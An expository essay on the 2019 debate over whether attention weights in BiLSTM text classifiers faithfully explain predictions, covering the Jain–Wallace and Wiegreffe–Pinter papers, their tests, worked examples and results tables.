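# In Defence of Attention as Explanation: The 2019 Reply, Its Tests and the Conditions Under Which They Hold

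## Attention in a text classifier, and the claim that it does not explain

Attention is a component of neural networks that process language. It assigns each position in a text an attention weight, and these weights are non-negative and sum to one. Attention uses them to compute a weighted average of the positions' vectors, which the rest of the network then uses. Attention first proved useful in machine translation in the mid-2010s and then spread to most language tasks. Because it gives one number per word, many researchers began showing texts with the heavily weighted words shaded, and presented the shading as an explanation of the model's prediction.

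Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on ten datasets and concluded that standard attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations. Later that year Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that such a claim depends on what counts as an explanation, and proposed four tests of when attention can serve as one. The dispute is mostly about faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. Plausible explanations are those that people find convincing, whether or not they are faithful.

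Bastings and Filippova (2020) observe in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that most of the debate concerns simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, whereas the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has many.

### From a film review to a heatmap

Jain and Wallace open with a negative film review. After fifteen minutes, the reviewer wonders whether to leave the theatre, sleep or keep watching, then stays to the end and concludes "what a waste of time". The trained classifier scores the review 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive.

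To reach that score, the model first replaces each word with a word embedding, a vector of 300 numbers that stands for the word wherever it occurs. An encoder, here a BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network), then turns the embeddings into hidden states. One half of the BiLSTM processes the text from the first word to the last, updating a running vector at each step, and the other half does the same from the last word to the first. Joining the two running vectors at position $t$ gives the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$, the model's vector for that position.

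The attention mechanism then turns each hidden state into a single score. In the additive form, on which the main results rest, the score is

$$e_t = \mathbf{v}^{\top}\tanh(W\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b}),$$

where training sets the values of $\mathbf{v}$, $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$. (In tasks with two texts, such as a passage and a question about it, a further term for the second text goes inside the tanh.) A softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

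$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp e_t}{\sum_k \exp e_k}.$$

Suppose a text consists only of the five words "what a waste of time", with invented scores of 0, 0, 3, 0 and 1. Exponentiating the scores gives 1, 1, 20.1, 1 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum, 25.8, gives weights of 0.039, 0.039, 0.778, 0.039 and 0.105. The two-point gap between the top two scores becomes a sevenfold gap between their weights, which is why softmax attention often seems to single out one word.

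Finally the model averages the hidden states with these weights and passes the result to an output layer:

$$\mathbf{h}_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t \mathbf{h}_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{h}_\alpha).$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ is another set of learned numbers and $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The heatmap shades the word at position $t$ in proportion to $\alpha_t$. In this review "waste" is shaded most heavily, and a reader will naturally conclude that it is why the model called the review negative.

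That conclusion treats a weight on a hidden state as a weight on a word, because $\alpha_t$ multiplies the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ but is displayed to the reader on the word itself. A BiLSTM has run over the entire review in both directions before attention is applied, so the hidden state at "was" can carry information about "waste", and the one at "waste" can carry information about everything around it. A central complaint in Bastings and Filippova is that attention weights describe one point in the computation, and by then the vectors may already contain information from other words.

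Because the average is linear, the input to $\sigma$ equals $\sum_t \alpha_t(\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t)$, the attention-weighted average of one number per position. If the encoder spreads the negative evidence so evenly that this number is about −4.6 at every position, the output is about 0.01 under any attention weights, even if "waste" gets zero weight. If only the hidden state at "waste" holds the negative evidence, moving weight away from it changes the prediction. A reader cannot tell from the heatmap alone which case applies.

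### Two measures of difference

Testing the heatmap means changing the attention weights and seeing how the prediction changes. This requires one measure of change for predictions and another for weights, and both sides of the dispute use the same two measures.

For predictions they use total variation distance (TVD), half the summed absolute difference between two sets of predicted probabilities:

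$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |\hat{y}_{1i}-\hat{y}_{2i}|.$$

If a model gives a review probabilities of 0.01 for positive and 0.99 for negative, and after some change gives 0.03 and 0.97, the TVD is half the sum of 0.02 and 0.02, or 0.02. With two classes, TVD is the size of the change in either class's predicted probability.

For attention weights they use Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of two distributions with their average $\bar{\alpha} = (\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/2$:

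$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar{\alpha}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{KL}[\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar{\alpha}], \qquad \text{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose a three-word text has attention weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the alternative weights are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Their average is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). The KL divergence of each from the average is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0, or about 0.31. The JSD is the mean of these two divergences, so it is also about 0.31.

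The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln 2, about 0.693, and two distributions reach that value when no position has weight in both, as with (1, 0) and (0, 1). Wherever one distribution has weight, the other has none, so the average of the two is half that weight and the ratio inside the logarithm is 2. Each term is therefore a weight times ln 2, and because the weights sum to one, the total is ln 2. This holds for texts of any length, so two heatmaps of a 2,000-word hospital record that shade entirely different words also have a divergence of 0.693.

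### The case against attention

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, two properties should hold. First, the weights should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters. Second, different weights should lead to different predictions, because otherwise the alternative weights are an equally plausible explanation of the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter call the first property consistency and the second exclusivity, meaning that no very different explanation fits the same prediction equally well.

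The tests covered classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The table lists the datasets and, for the BiLSTM, the average Kendall correlations that Jain and Wallace report between attention weights and two kinds of importance score. Multiple figures in a cell refer to the classes or sub-tasks in order.

| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Correlation with gradient scores | Correlation with leave-one-out scores |
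|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | negative or positive sentence from a film review | 19 | 0.31 / 0.37 | 0.27 / 0.28 |
| IMDB | negative or positive film review | 179 | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.30 |
| ADR Tweets | does a tweet mention an adverse drug reaction | 20 | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.42 |
| 20 Newsgroups | baseball or hockey post | 115 | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.08 / 0.16 |
| AG News | world or business article | 36 | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.39 |
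| Diabetes (MIMIC) | does a hospital discharge summary carry the diabetes code | 1,858 | 0.36 / 0.31 | 0.29 / 0.24 |
| Anemia (MIMIC) | acute or chronic anaemia, from discharge summaries | 2,188 | 0.48 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| CNN | fill in the missing name in a statement about a news article | 761 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| bAbI | questions that need one, two or three facts from a short story | 8 / 67 / 421 | 0.32 / 0.25 / 0.28 | 0.35 / 0.32 / 0.24 |
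| SNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither, for sentence pairs | 14 | 0.33 / 0.39 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.42 / 0.41 |

Both importance scores are attribution methods, which score each input word by its contribution to a prediction. The gradient score measures how fast the output changes when the input at one word changes very slightly. Jain and Wallace computed it with the attention weights frozen, so it measures only how much a word matters given the attention the heatmap shows for it. For the leave-one-out score, they deleted a word, ran the model again and recorded the TVD between the two predictions.

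Kendall's tau compares two rankings by checking every pair of words. It is 1 if the rankings order all pairs the same way, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one reverses the other. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.37, the higher of the two SST gradient figures, means that attention and gradients order about 68 per cent of word pairs the same way. On 20 Newsgroups, the figures of 0.18 and 0.11 correspond to 59 and 56 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. In the film review, the tau with gradients was 0.29.

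These are averages over texts, and statistical significance adds limited information because it depends partly on text length. On SST the correlation with gradients was significant for 42 per cent of texts in one class and 52 per cent in the other. On the Diabetes task it was significant for every text, though the average correlations, 0.36 and 0.31, were no stronger than on SST. A record of 2,000 words gives a significance test far more data than a sentence of 19. Jain and Wallace think attention behaves intuitively on tasks where a single word determines the label, as "diabetic" does in a discharge summary, or where the answer is a snippet of the passage. Sentiment and inference tasks lack such words, and an explanation would be most useful there. The weak agreement also depends on the BiLSTM, since attention tracked the importance scores much more closely in a model that averages word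 embeddings without a recurrent encoder.

Jain and Wallace tested the second property, that different weights should give different predictions, by changing the weights in two experiments. In the simpler one, they kept the trained model's hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled the attention weights among the positions, and computed the new prediction. They did this 100 times per text and took the median TVD from the original output. For the film review, the median was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts in which one word held a very large weight and shuffling still barely changed the prediction.

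Random shuffling can miss the worst case, so the other experiment searched for it. For each text, an optimiser looked for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the model's own while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. The prediction could shift by a TVD of at most 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and small shifts add up. The search looked for several such distributions and rewarded JSD both from the original weights and from one another. For the film review, it found a heatmap centred on "was" that left the score at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for that score.

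Like the film review, a large share of texts in most datasets had adversarial weights with a JSD close to the ceiling of 0.69. The search had moved nearly all the attention to other words while barely changing the prediction. This was only slightly harder where the model had concentrated its attention on one word, and every dataset contained texts with a high top weight and very different adversarial weights. Replacing additive attention with the scaled dot-product form gave comparable results.

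The clearest exception was the Diabetes task. For patients whom the model classed as diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the adversarial search could not get far from the original weights. The search could move much further from them for patients classed as not diabetic. Jain and Wallace conjecture that a few words are near-certain evidence of the diagnosis, so the prediction drops once attention leaves them, whereas a record without those words does not need attention in any particular place. They regard the task as an exception to the rule, but it indicates that the result depends on how a task distributes its evidence over a text, and not on attention alone.

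Jain and Wallace also conceded limits. They had tried only a handful of attention variants and no tasks with text output, such as translation. They did not regard gradient or leave-one-out scores as ground truth, though these agreed with each other better than either agreed with BiLSTM attention, and they admitted that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. They also granted two points about the adversarial search that the reply would argue much more strongly. The model's own attention mechanism might be unlikely ever to produce the weights the search found, and a prediction might have several plausible explanations. They held that the model should then highlight all of them, but allowed that others might accept one sufficient explanation.

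Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently reached a similar verdict with a less demanding test, which measured only whether attention weights rank the hidden states, rather than the words, by importance. In classifiers for topics and review ratings, with five or ten classes, they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and recomputed the output. Erasing the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, which is evidence that the weights track importance. But in their main recurrent models, erasing the largest weight left the decision unchanged for at least 84 per cent of texts on each dataset. They then ranked the weights and erased them, highest-ranked first, until the decision changed. They compared ranking by the size of the weights with ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect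 to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking changed the decision sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight ranking did. Models with recurrent encoders often kept the same decision until the weights for a very large part of the text had been erased, while the decision changed much earlier in models whose encoders covered only a few neighbouring words. Serrano and Smith infer that the recurrent encoder spreads the evidence across many positions, so their measurements also reflect the gap between hidden states and words. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

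### What the reply accepted and what it contested

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered a revised version of *Attention is not Explanation*, posted after an online exchange about the first round of criticism. They tested only the BiLSTM, on the binary classification tasks, and left out the drug-reaction tweets, some of which were no longer available. They found the correlation experiments convincing, so both sides agree that attention weights in these models correlate only weakly with gradient and leave-one-out scores.

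Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the counterfactual experiments because a trained model's attention weights are not free to vary. A component with its own parameters computes them, and that component was trained together with the encoder and the output layer. Shuffling or optimising the weights directly ignores this dependence. The search for alternative weights was also loosely constrained. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and the prediction is a single number, so many combinations of weights give the same prediction, and the search could start afresh on every text. Jain and Wallace also did not measure how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs of the same model, so it is hard to say how unusual a JSD of 0.6 is. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that even where alternative weights exist, they show only that the original heatmap is one of several explanations.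 Nobody had yet trained a model that would produce the alternative weights by itself across a whole dataset.

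## The argument from definitions: what "explanation" has to mean

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that Jain and Wallace tested one meaning of "explanation" but drew a conclusion about explanation in general. They also raise two objections to the experiments that altered the attention weights, and these matter even to a reader who insists on the strictest meaning of the word.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

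Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with a system that predicts rain. When someone asks how it knew, the system might cite ocean streams, atmospheric pressure or cloud formations, or it might answer that the god of thunder is angry. Few people would find the thunder answer convincing, so it is not plausible. But if the system does derive its forecasts from that idea, the thunder answer is the faithful one, and the designer needs it to correct the system.

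An explanation can also satisfy users while misleading them about how a system works. For example, a system could forecast from the god's mood but print a paragraph about air pressure. Attention heatmaps can mislead in the same way. For the film review, readers find a heatmap that shades "waste" more convincing than one that shades "was", but their preference is no evidence about which hidden states determined the score.

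Some uses need a faithful explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter describe a system that reads a prisoner's court documents and arrest record and recommends whether to grant bail. If the recommendation depends on the words "white" or "black", the people responsible for the system need to know, and an explanation chosen for its appeal could hide that dependence. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in this setting.

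Wiegreffe and Pinter take the two senses from earlier writing on machine learning. Cynthia Rudin (2018) defines explainability as a plausible reconstruction of the decision process, which need not be faithful. Mark Riedl (2019) compares such explanations to the plausible stories people invent to justify a past action, even if those stories are inaccurate about the neural processes behind it. Zachary Lipton (2016) contrasts explanation after the fact with transparency, which means that people understand the model. Transparency has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form requires only that some part of the model correspond to something a person can grasp, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) call a "cognitive chunk". Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention meets that requirement because a weighting of hidden states is easy to understand. The stronger form requires understanding the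 whole model. Rudin's "interpretability" is close to the stronger form, and her example is the coefficients of a linear regression, which show how the output depends on every input.

Whether exclusivity is a fair requirement depends on which kind of explanation one wants. If an explanation only has to be plausible, it need not be exclusive, since two different stories can each justify the same action. The test is then whether people find the shaded words convincing, and Jain and Wallace did not ask any people. For explanations that have to show how inputs led to the output, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that exclusivity is well defined and that testing it by altering the attention weights is a valuable idea. If a model can give the same prediction under very different weights, the weights alone don't show how it used its inputs.

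This part of the defence protects earlier work that offered attention weights as plausible rationales, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say outright that neither paper invalidates such work. It is less effective against Jain and Wallace, who had the strict sense in mind but had not said so clearly. Even before the revision, they asked whether attention provides "transparency", cited Lipton for the definition in a footnote, and warned against shading words as "responsible for" a prediction.

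Anyone who defends attention only as a plausible explanation also cannot later cite studies of what people find convincing as evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether the explanation helps people make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at the task because they would trust the better-looking heatmaps, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model made its prediction.

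### "Attention distribution is not a primitive"

With faithfulness as the standard, the dispute turns on the counterfactual experiments. The objection that Wiegreffe and Pinter head "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive" can be set out in four steps:

1. Training sets the parameters that compute the attention weights together with those of the encoder and the output layer, so the parts depend on one another.
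2. The reason for reading the weights as an explanation is that the model learned to attend to those words.
3. Jain and Wallace kept the trained encoder and output layer but inserted weights that no trained component had computed.
4. Therefore the inserted weights are not rival explanations of the model's prediction.

Nobody disputes the first and third steps. Jain and Wallace describe the last part of the network as a function of two inputs, the hidden states and the attention weights, and vary only the weights.

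The second step is open to doubt, because a learned weight may have no effect on the prediction. In the earlier case, the encoder has spread the negative evidence so evenly that every position contributes about −4.6. The trained attention component still computes weights for that text, and the heatmap still shades some words more than others, but any other weights would give the same prediction. So weights can be learned and still not faithfully explain a prediction.

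The conclusion holds against only one of the two uses that Jain and Wallace made of the experiment. They called the adversarial weights an equally plausible explanation of the same output. Supporting that claim requires showing that a model could arrive at such weights by itself, and Wiegreffe and Pinter went on to look for such a model by training whole models with different attention. But the experiment also tests whether the prediction depended on the weights at all, and for this test it doesn't matter where the inserted values came from. An engineer can find out whether a valve affects the pressure in a pipe by turning it by hand, even if a controller normally turns it. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the film review's weights, its score moved by a median of only 0.006, which is true of the trained model whether or not it would ever have produced the shuffled weights.

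### "Existence does not entail exclusivity"

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that people who show a heatmap offer attention as an explanation, not as the only one. A BiLSTM can easily produce hidden states that combine into the same prediction in many ways, but the attention component still computes one particular weighting. They conclude that the existence of other weightings does not make that one false or meaningless.

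A three-word text shows what is right in this. Call $s_t = \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t$ the token score at position $t$, so that the number that goes into the output function $\sigma$ is the attention-weighted average of the token scores. Let the scores be 3, 3 and −1. Two very different sets of weights then give the same result:

$$0.8(3) + 0.1(3) + 0.1(-1) = 2.6, \qquad 0.1(3) + 0.8(3) + 0.1(-1) = 2.6.$$

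Either way the predicted probability is about 0.93. The two sets of weights are the pair compared earlier, with a JSD of about 0.31.

Suppose the model computed the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The heatmap then shades the first word, and in one sense it is accurate, since 2.4 of the 2.6 came through the first position. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the model needed the first position, because the second would have served just as well. By the same reasoning, Jain and Wallace go too far when they say that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the film review's score. The hidden state at each word may hold enough negative evidence to produce the prediction on its own.

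The heatmap in this example gives the second and third words the same pale shade, although one supports the prediction and the other opposes it. Moving the large weight to the third position would lower the average to −0.2 and the probability to about 0.45. Readers need the token scores, which anyone with the model can compute, to tell which of the pale words could have replaced the dark one.

The reply's point, as Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) put it in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, is that several plausible explanations can coexist with a similar degree of faithfulness. That is a reasonable position, but it limits what readers can infer from a heatmap. They usually take dark words to matter and pale words not to. If the heatmap is only one of several explanations, they can't infer that the pale words don't matter.

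### How much freedom the weights have

The search for adversarial weights was loosely constrained, which is why its success did not surprise Wiegreffe and Pinter. A text of $n$ words has $n$ attention weights, which must sum to one, so $n-1$ dimensions are free. Keeping the weighted average of the token scores at a given value removes one more, unless all the scores are equal, in which case every set of weights gives the same prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so 177 dimensions remain. Softmax weights are always above zero, so they can move at least a little in every one of these directions. In the three-word example, one dimension remains, because the third weight must stay at 0.1 but the first two words can share the other 0.9 in any proportion. Jain and Wallace also allowed the prediction to shift slightly, which gave the search a little more room.

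The count does not settle the matter, however, because it gives the number of directions in which the weights can move and not how far they can go. Imagine a hospital discharge summary of 1,858 words, the average length in the Diabetes dataset, in which the token score is 6 at the word "diabetic" and −4 everywhere else. Suppose that the model's weighted average is 4. Then "diabetic" must have a weight of exactly 0.8, since

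$$0.8(6) + 0.2(-4) = 4.$$

There are still 1,856 free dimensions, but they only redistribute the remaining 0.2 among the other words. The JSD from the original weights therefore cannot exceed 0.2 ln 2, or about 0.14, compared with a general maximum of 0.693. Jain and Wallace saw much the same pattern for patients their model classed as diabetic.

So even with a long text and a single output score, the search can succeed only if there is redundancy, meaning enough positions with similar token scores for one to stand in for another. Redundancy is a property of the trained model, and where there is a lot of it, a heatmap that singles out one word is misleading for the reason Jain and Wallace gave. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that the search had very few constraints, but that doesn't make its results uninformative.

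The freedom to change the attention weights without changing the output shrinks as a task has more possible answers. With $K$ classes, keeping every predicted probability the same leaves $n-K$ dimensions in which the weights can vary, in general. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that the weights were considerably harder to shuffle without changing the output in the CNN task, where the answer is one of the names in a news article. They also note that in the adversarial heatmaps Jain and Wallace printed for question answering, the search had moved the attention to another occurrence of the correct answer, which hardly counts as a different explanation. JSD treats two occurrences of the same name as unrelated positions, so a large value does not always mean that the second heatmap would tell a reader something different.

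### The blog posts of 2019 and the revised paper

Before they wrote their paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter made a preliminary version of this argument in a post on Pinter's Medium page, and Jain replied with his own post. *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, a joint talk by Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), summarises both. In their post, Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that explanation can mean many things and that detaching the attention scores from the component that computes them degrades the model. They also criticised the correlation experiments, arguing that rank correlation is not always appropriate and that baselines were missing. In the published reply, they dropped that criticism and called the experiments convincing.

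Jain admitted that he and Wallace had not made it clear enough that they treated faithfulness as a necessary part of any explanation. On the correlations, he asked whether gradient and leave-one-out scores agree with each other, and he noted that a rank correlation ignores magnitudes, so a long tail of unimportant words can artificially lower it. He also asked why anyone should expect an attention weight to belong to a particular input word after the encoder has mixed the words.

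He conceded both objections but raised a question about each. He agreed that the proper thing to study is the attention model rather than a single heatmap, but asked why researchers then display heatmaps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used.

Jain's question about displaying heatmaps is hard for a defender to answer. If attention weights have meaning only as the output of a trained component working across a whole dataset, then one shaded review is weak evidence of anything, and the case for attention has to be made with measurements over many texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accepted this when they wrote that heatmaps over the original words can be misleading. In their example, the vector at the word "movie" might be only 80 per cent "movie", with the rest coming from "the"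 and "good".

The three-word example only partly answers the question about causes. The attention weights and token scores together show exactly how much each position contributed to the output (2.4, 0.3 and −0.1), and in that sense they show which of two sufficient positions the model used. But these are contributions of hidden states, and in a BiLSTM the first position's score may come from the second word. Neither the weights nor the token scores can reveal that. Attention can therefore identify which hidden state caused the output without identifying which word did, even though the heatmap displays words.

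The third version of Jain and Wallace's paper, posted after the exchange, reflects some of this. The earlier text started from the assumption that attention provides an explanation, which the revision changes to a faithful explanation. The earlier text also reported that standard attention mechanisms fail both tests, and the revision limits this finding to BiLSTMs. The revision keeps the original title, adds the comparison between gradient and leave-one-out scores that Jain had raised, includes the two concessions described earlier about the adversarial search, and thanks Pinter and Wiegreffe.

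### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

A year later, Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed how researchers test faithfulness and found unstated assumptions in every method. Two of these assumptions bear directly on exclusivity. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace rely on it when they compare two heatmaps for one decision and treat the difference as evidence against attention. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg find that Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on this one, since they look for a second model that imitates the first while attending to different words.

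Jacovi and Goldberg state these assumptions without defending them, and both are doubtful for the same reason. Two models may reach the same predictions by different reasoning, just as two people can reach the same total by adding a column of figures from the top or from the bottom. If they do, faithful heatmaps of the two models should differ, and the difference would refute neither heatmap. So even if faithfulness is the standard, exclusivity is a fair demand only if the same outputs imply the same reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter could have contested that premise, but they accepted the demand for exclusivity and built a better test of it.

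Another assumption, which underlies heatmaps of every kind, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The phrase "not good" is an obvious difficulty, because the effect of each word depends on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg note that other researchers have criticised this assumption with reason, and they do not necessarily endorse it themselves.

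Jacovi and Goldberg's main complaint is that researchers treat faithfulness as something a method either has or lacks, and then disprove it with a counter-example. They think this is unproductive because researchers can nearly always find one. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information and will differ from that reasoning for some inputs. Bibal and colleagues make the related observation that if faithfulness were all that mattered, the most faithful explanation of a black-box model would be the model itself, which nobody could use.

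Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. The Diabetes results fit this proposal well. The same model produces heatmaps that shade words the prediction depends on when it classes a patient as diabetic, but its heatmaps may reveal very little when it classes a patient as not diabetic. A general verdict on attention would therefore be wrong about one of the two groups.

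This helps the reply, which concluded that the usefulness of attention varies with the dataset and the model, and which Jacovi and Goldberg cite for that idea. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever displays the heatmap. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against trusting any method because it is supposedly interpretable by design, and they name attention as a case where later work cast doubt on such a claim. But their proposal lacks a scale for faithfulness, and without one, people can defend almost any heatmap as "faithful to a degree". They call for a way to say when a method is faithful enough to be useful in practice, and leave the formal definition and the measurements as a challenge to the field.

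### Whether attention can give causal explanations

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, approach the question from the philosophy of science, which has logical, causal and functional theories of explanation. They apply the interventionist theory, a causal theory. Under this theory, one variable explains another if changing the first would change the second in a stable way. The change must be surgical, meaning it alters the first variable without disturbing anything else that affects the second. They argue that nobody can intervene on attention in a neural network while holding the other variables fixed, and conclude that causal explanations from attention layers over text are impossible.

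Grimsley and colleagues start from much the same premise as Wiegreffe and Pinter, that the weights are inseparable from the rest of the model, but use it to argue that attention cannot be an explanation, at least not a causal one. Wiegreffe and Pinter use it to discredit Jain and Wallace's experiments, and so to keep open the possibility that attention explains.

"Impossible" seems too strong for the classifiers in this dispute, where the attention weights enter the computation after the hidden states. Overwriting the weights leaves the hidden states unchanged and can affect the output only through the weighted average. It also cuts the weights off from the component that normally computes them, but interventionists usually define an intervention as a change that does this. The experiments therefore seem surgical enough to show whether the weights affect the output, but they do not isolate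 the influence of individual words. Lowering the weight at "waste" reduces the influence of everything the encoder has mixed into that hidden state, and if other hidden states carry information about "waste", part of the word's influence remains. The conclusion of Grimsley and colleagues is much easier to accept for the claim about words that a heatmap suggests.

They think attention can still explain something. Where surgical intervention fails, they recommend non-causal explanation, of which philosophers have developed several forms. On the pragmatic theory, an explanation is a relevant answer to a why-question asked against a particular set of alternatives. On psychological theories, an explanation is whatever gives its audience a sense of understanding, which is close to what Rudin and Riedl mean by a plausible explanation. A defender of attention who uses "explanation" in one of these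 senses has a respectable philosophical tradition to draw on.

A heatmap defended in this way is of no use in the bail case, though. Somebody checking that system wants to know whether the recommendation would have been different without the word "black", and a sense of understanding does not answer that causal question. For such uses, the defender has to claim faithfulness and support the claim with evidence that attention weights affect the predictions of the particular model on the particular task.

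## Removing learned attention: uniform weights and the tasks that need attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter begin their own experiments by taking learned attention away. They retrain the BiLSTM classifier with every attention weight fixed at $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of words in the text, and change nothing else. The output becomes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t\Big),$$

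so each hidden state counts equally and a heatmap would give every word the same shade. The encoder and output layer train under this constraint from the start. The uniform baseline therefore measures how well the architecture can do a task without learned attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if the uniform-weights baseline does as well as the base model, there is no point in using the attention weights for any kind of explanation: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Adversarial weights found on such a task are therefore no evidence against attention in general, because the task cannot test whether learned weights explain anything.

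The table gives F1 scores for the six tasks. The last column has the scores that Jain and Wallace report for the same kind of model with learned attention.

| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform weights | Difference | Learned attention in Jain and Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 | 0.79 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 | 0.88 |
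| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 | 0.81 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 | 0.94 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention offers little or no improvement on three of the tasks. They drop the two news datasets from their later experiments but keep SST, which they call borderline.

The results hardly justify the line between the tasks kept and those dropped. Wiegreffe and Pinter kept SST, where learned and uniform attention differ by 0.009, but dropped 20 Newsgroups, where they differ by 0.008. That is roughly fifteen extra errors on the 1,725 test sentences of SST and three on the 334 test posts of 20 Newsgroups. The two teams' scores for learned attention also differ by about 0.02 on both SST and IMDb, so even the IMDb result is about the size of the discrepancy between two implementations of one model. Only the hospital tasks show a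 clearly larger effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter later defend keeping SST because its attention weights barely change when they retrain the model from other random starting points. But a model can compute the same weights every time without needing them for the task.

The large drop on Diabetes makes sense because a single word can settle the answer. In a record of 1,858 words, uniform weights give that word's hidden state a weight of about 0.0005, so the encoder has to copy the evidence into many other hidden states for it to have much effect on the prediction. Uniform weights reduce performance on this task far more in a model that reads each word in isolation and so cannot copy the evidence. Record length does not fully explain the drop, since the anaemia records are longer and the loss there is smaller.

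### A model can use attention that it could have done without

Even identical scores would not show whether the base model uses its attention. The two models are trained separately, and the base model may have come to depend on learned attention even if the task can be learned without it. The reader of a heatmap wants to know whether that one model's prediction depended on the shaded positions.

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, replaced the attention weights with uniform ones, or with random numbers between 0 and 1 rescaled to sum to one. In one condition they did this during both training and testing, so the rest of the model could adapt. In the other they trained the model normally and replaced the weights only at test time. They also shuffled the learned weights among positions, but only at test time, because their software could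 not train through a shuffle.

They did this for three kinds of task: single-text classification (reviews and news articles), pair tasks (question answering and natural language inference on SNLI and MultiNLI), and generation (English–German translation). They scored translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives their results for additive attention. "Trained" means the replacement was in place throughout, and "swapped" means it was made only at test time. Changes are in percentage points of accuracy, or in BLEU points for the two translation sets.

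| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform, trained | Uniform, swapped | Random, trained | Random, swapped | Shuffled, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −0.6 | −6.4 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −0.4 | −6.4 | −7.8 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.6 | −43.1 | −41.0 |
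| MultiNLI | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −26.7 | −28.6 | −27.6 |
| CNN | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −30.9 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, one fact | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −45.0 | −62.0 | −67.8 |
| bAbI, two facts | 95.8 | −47.4 | −60.4 | −47.3 | −60.4 | −68.3 |
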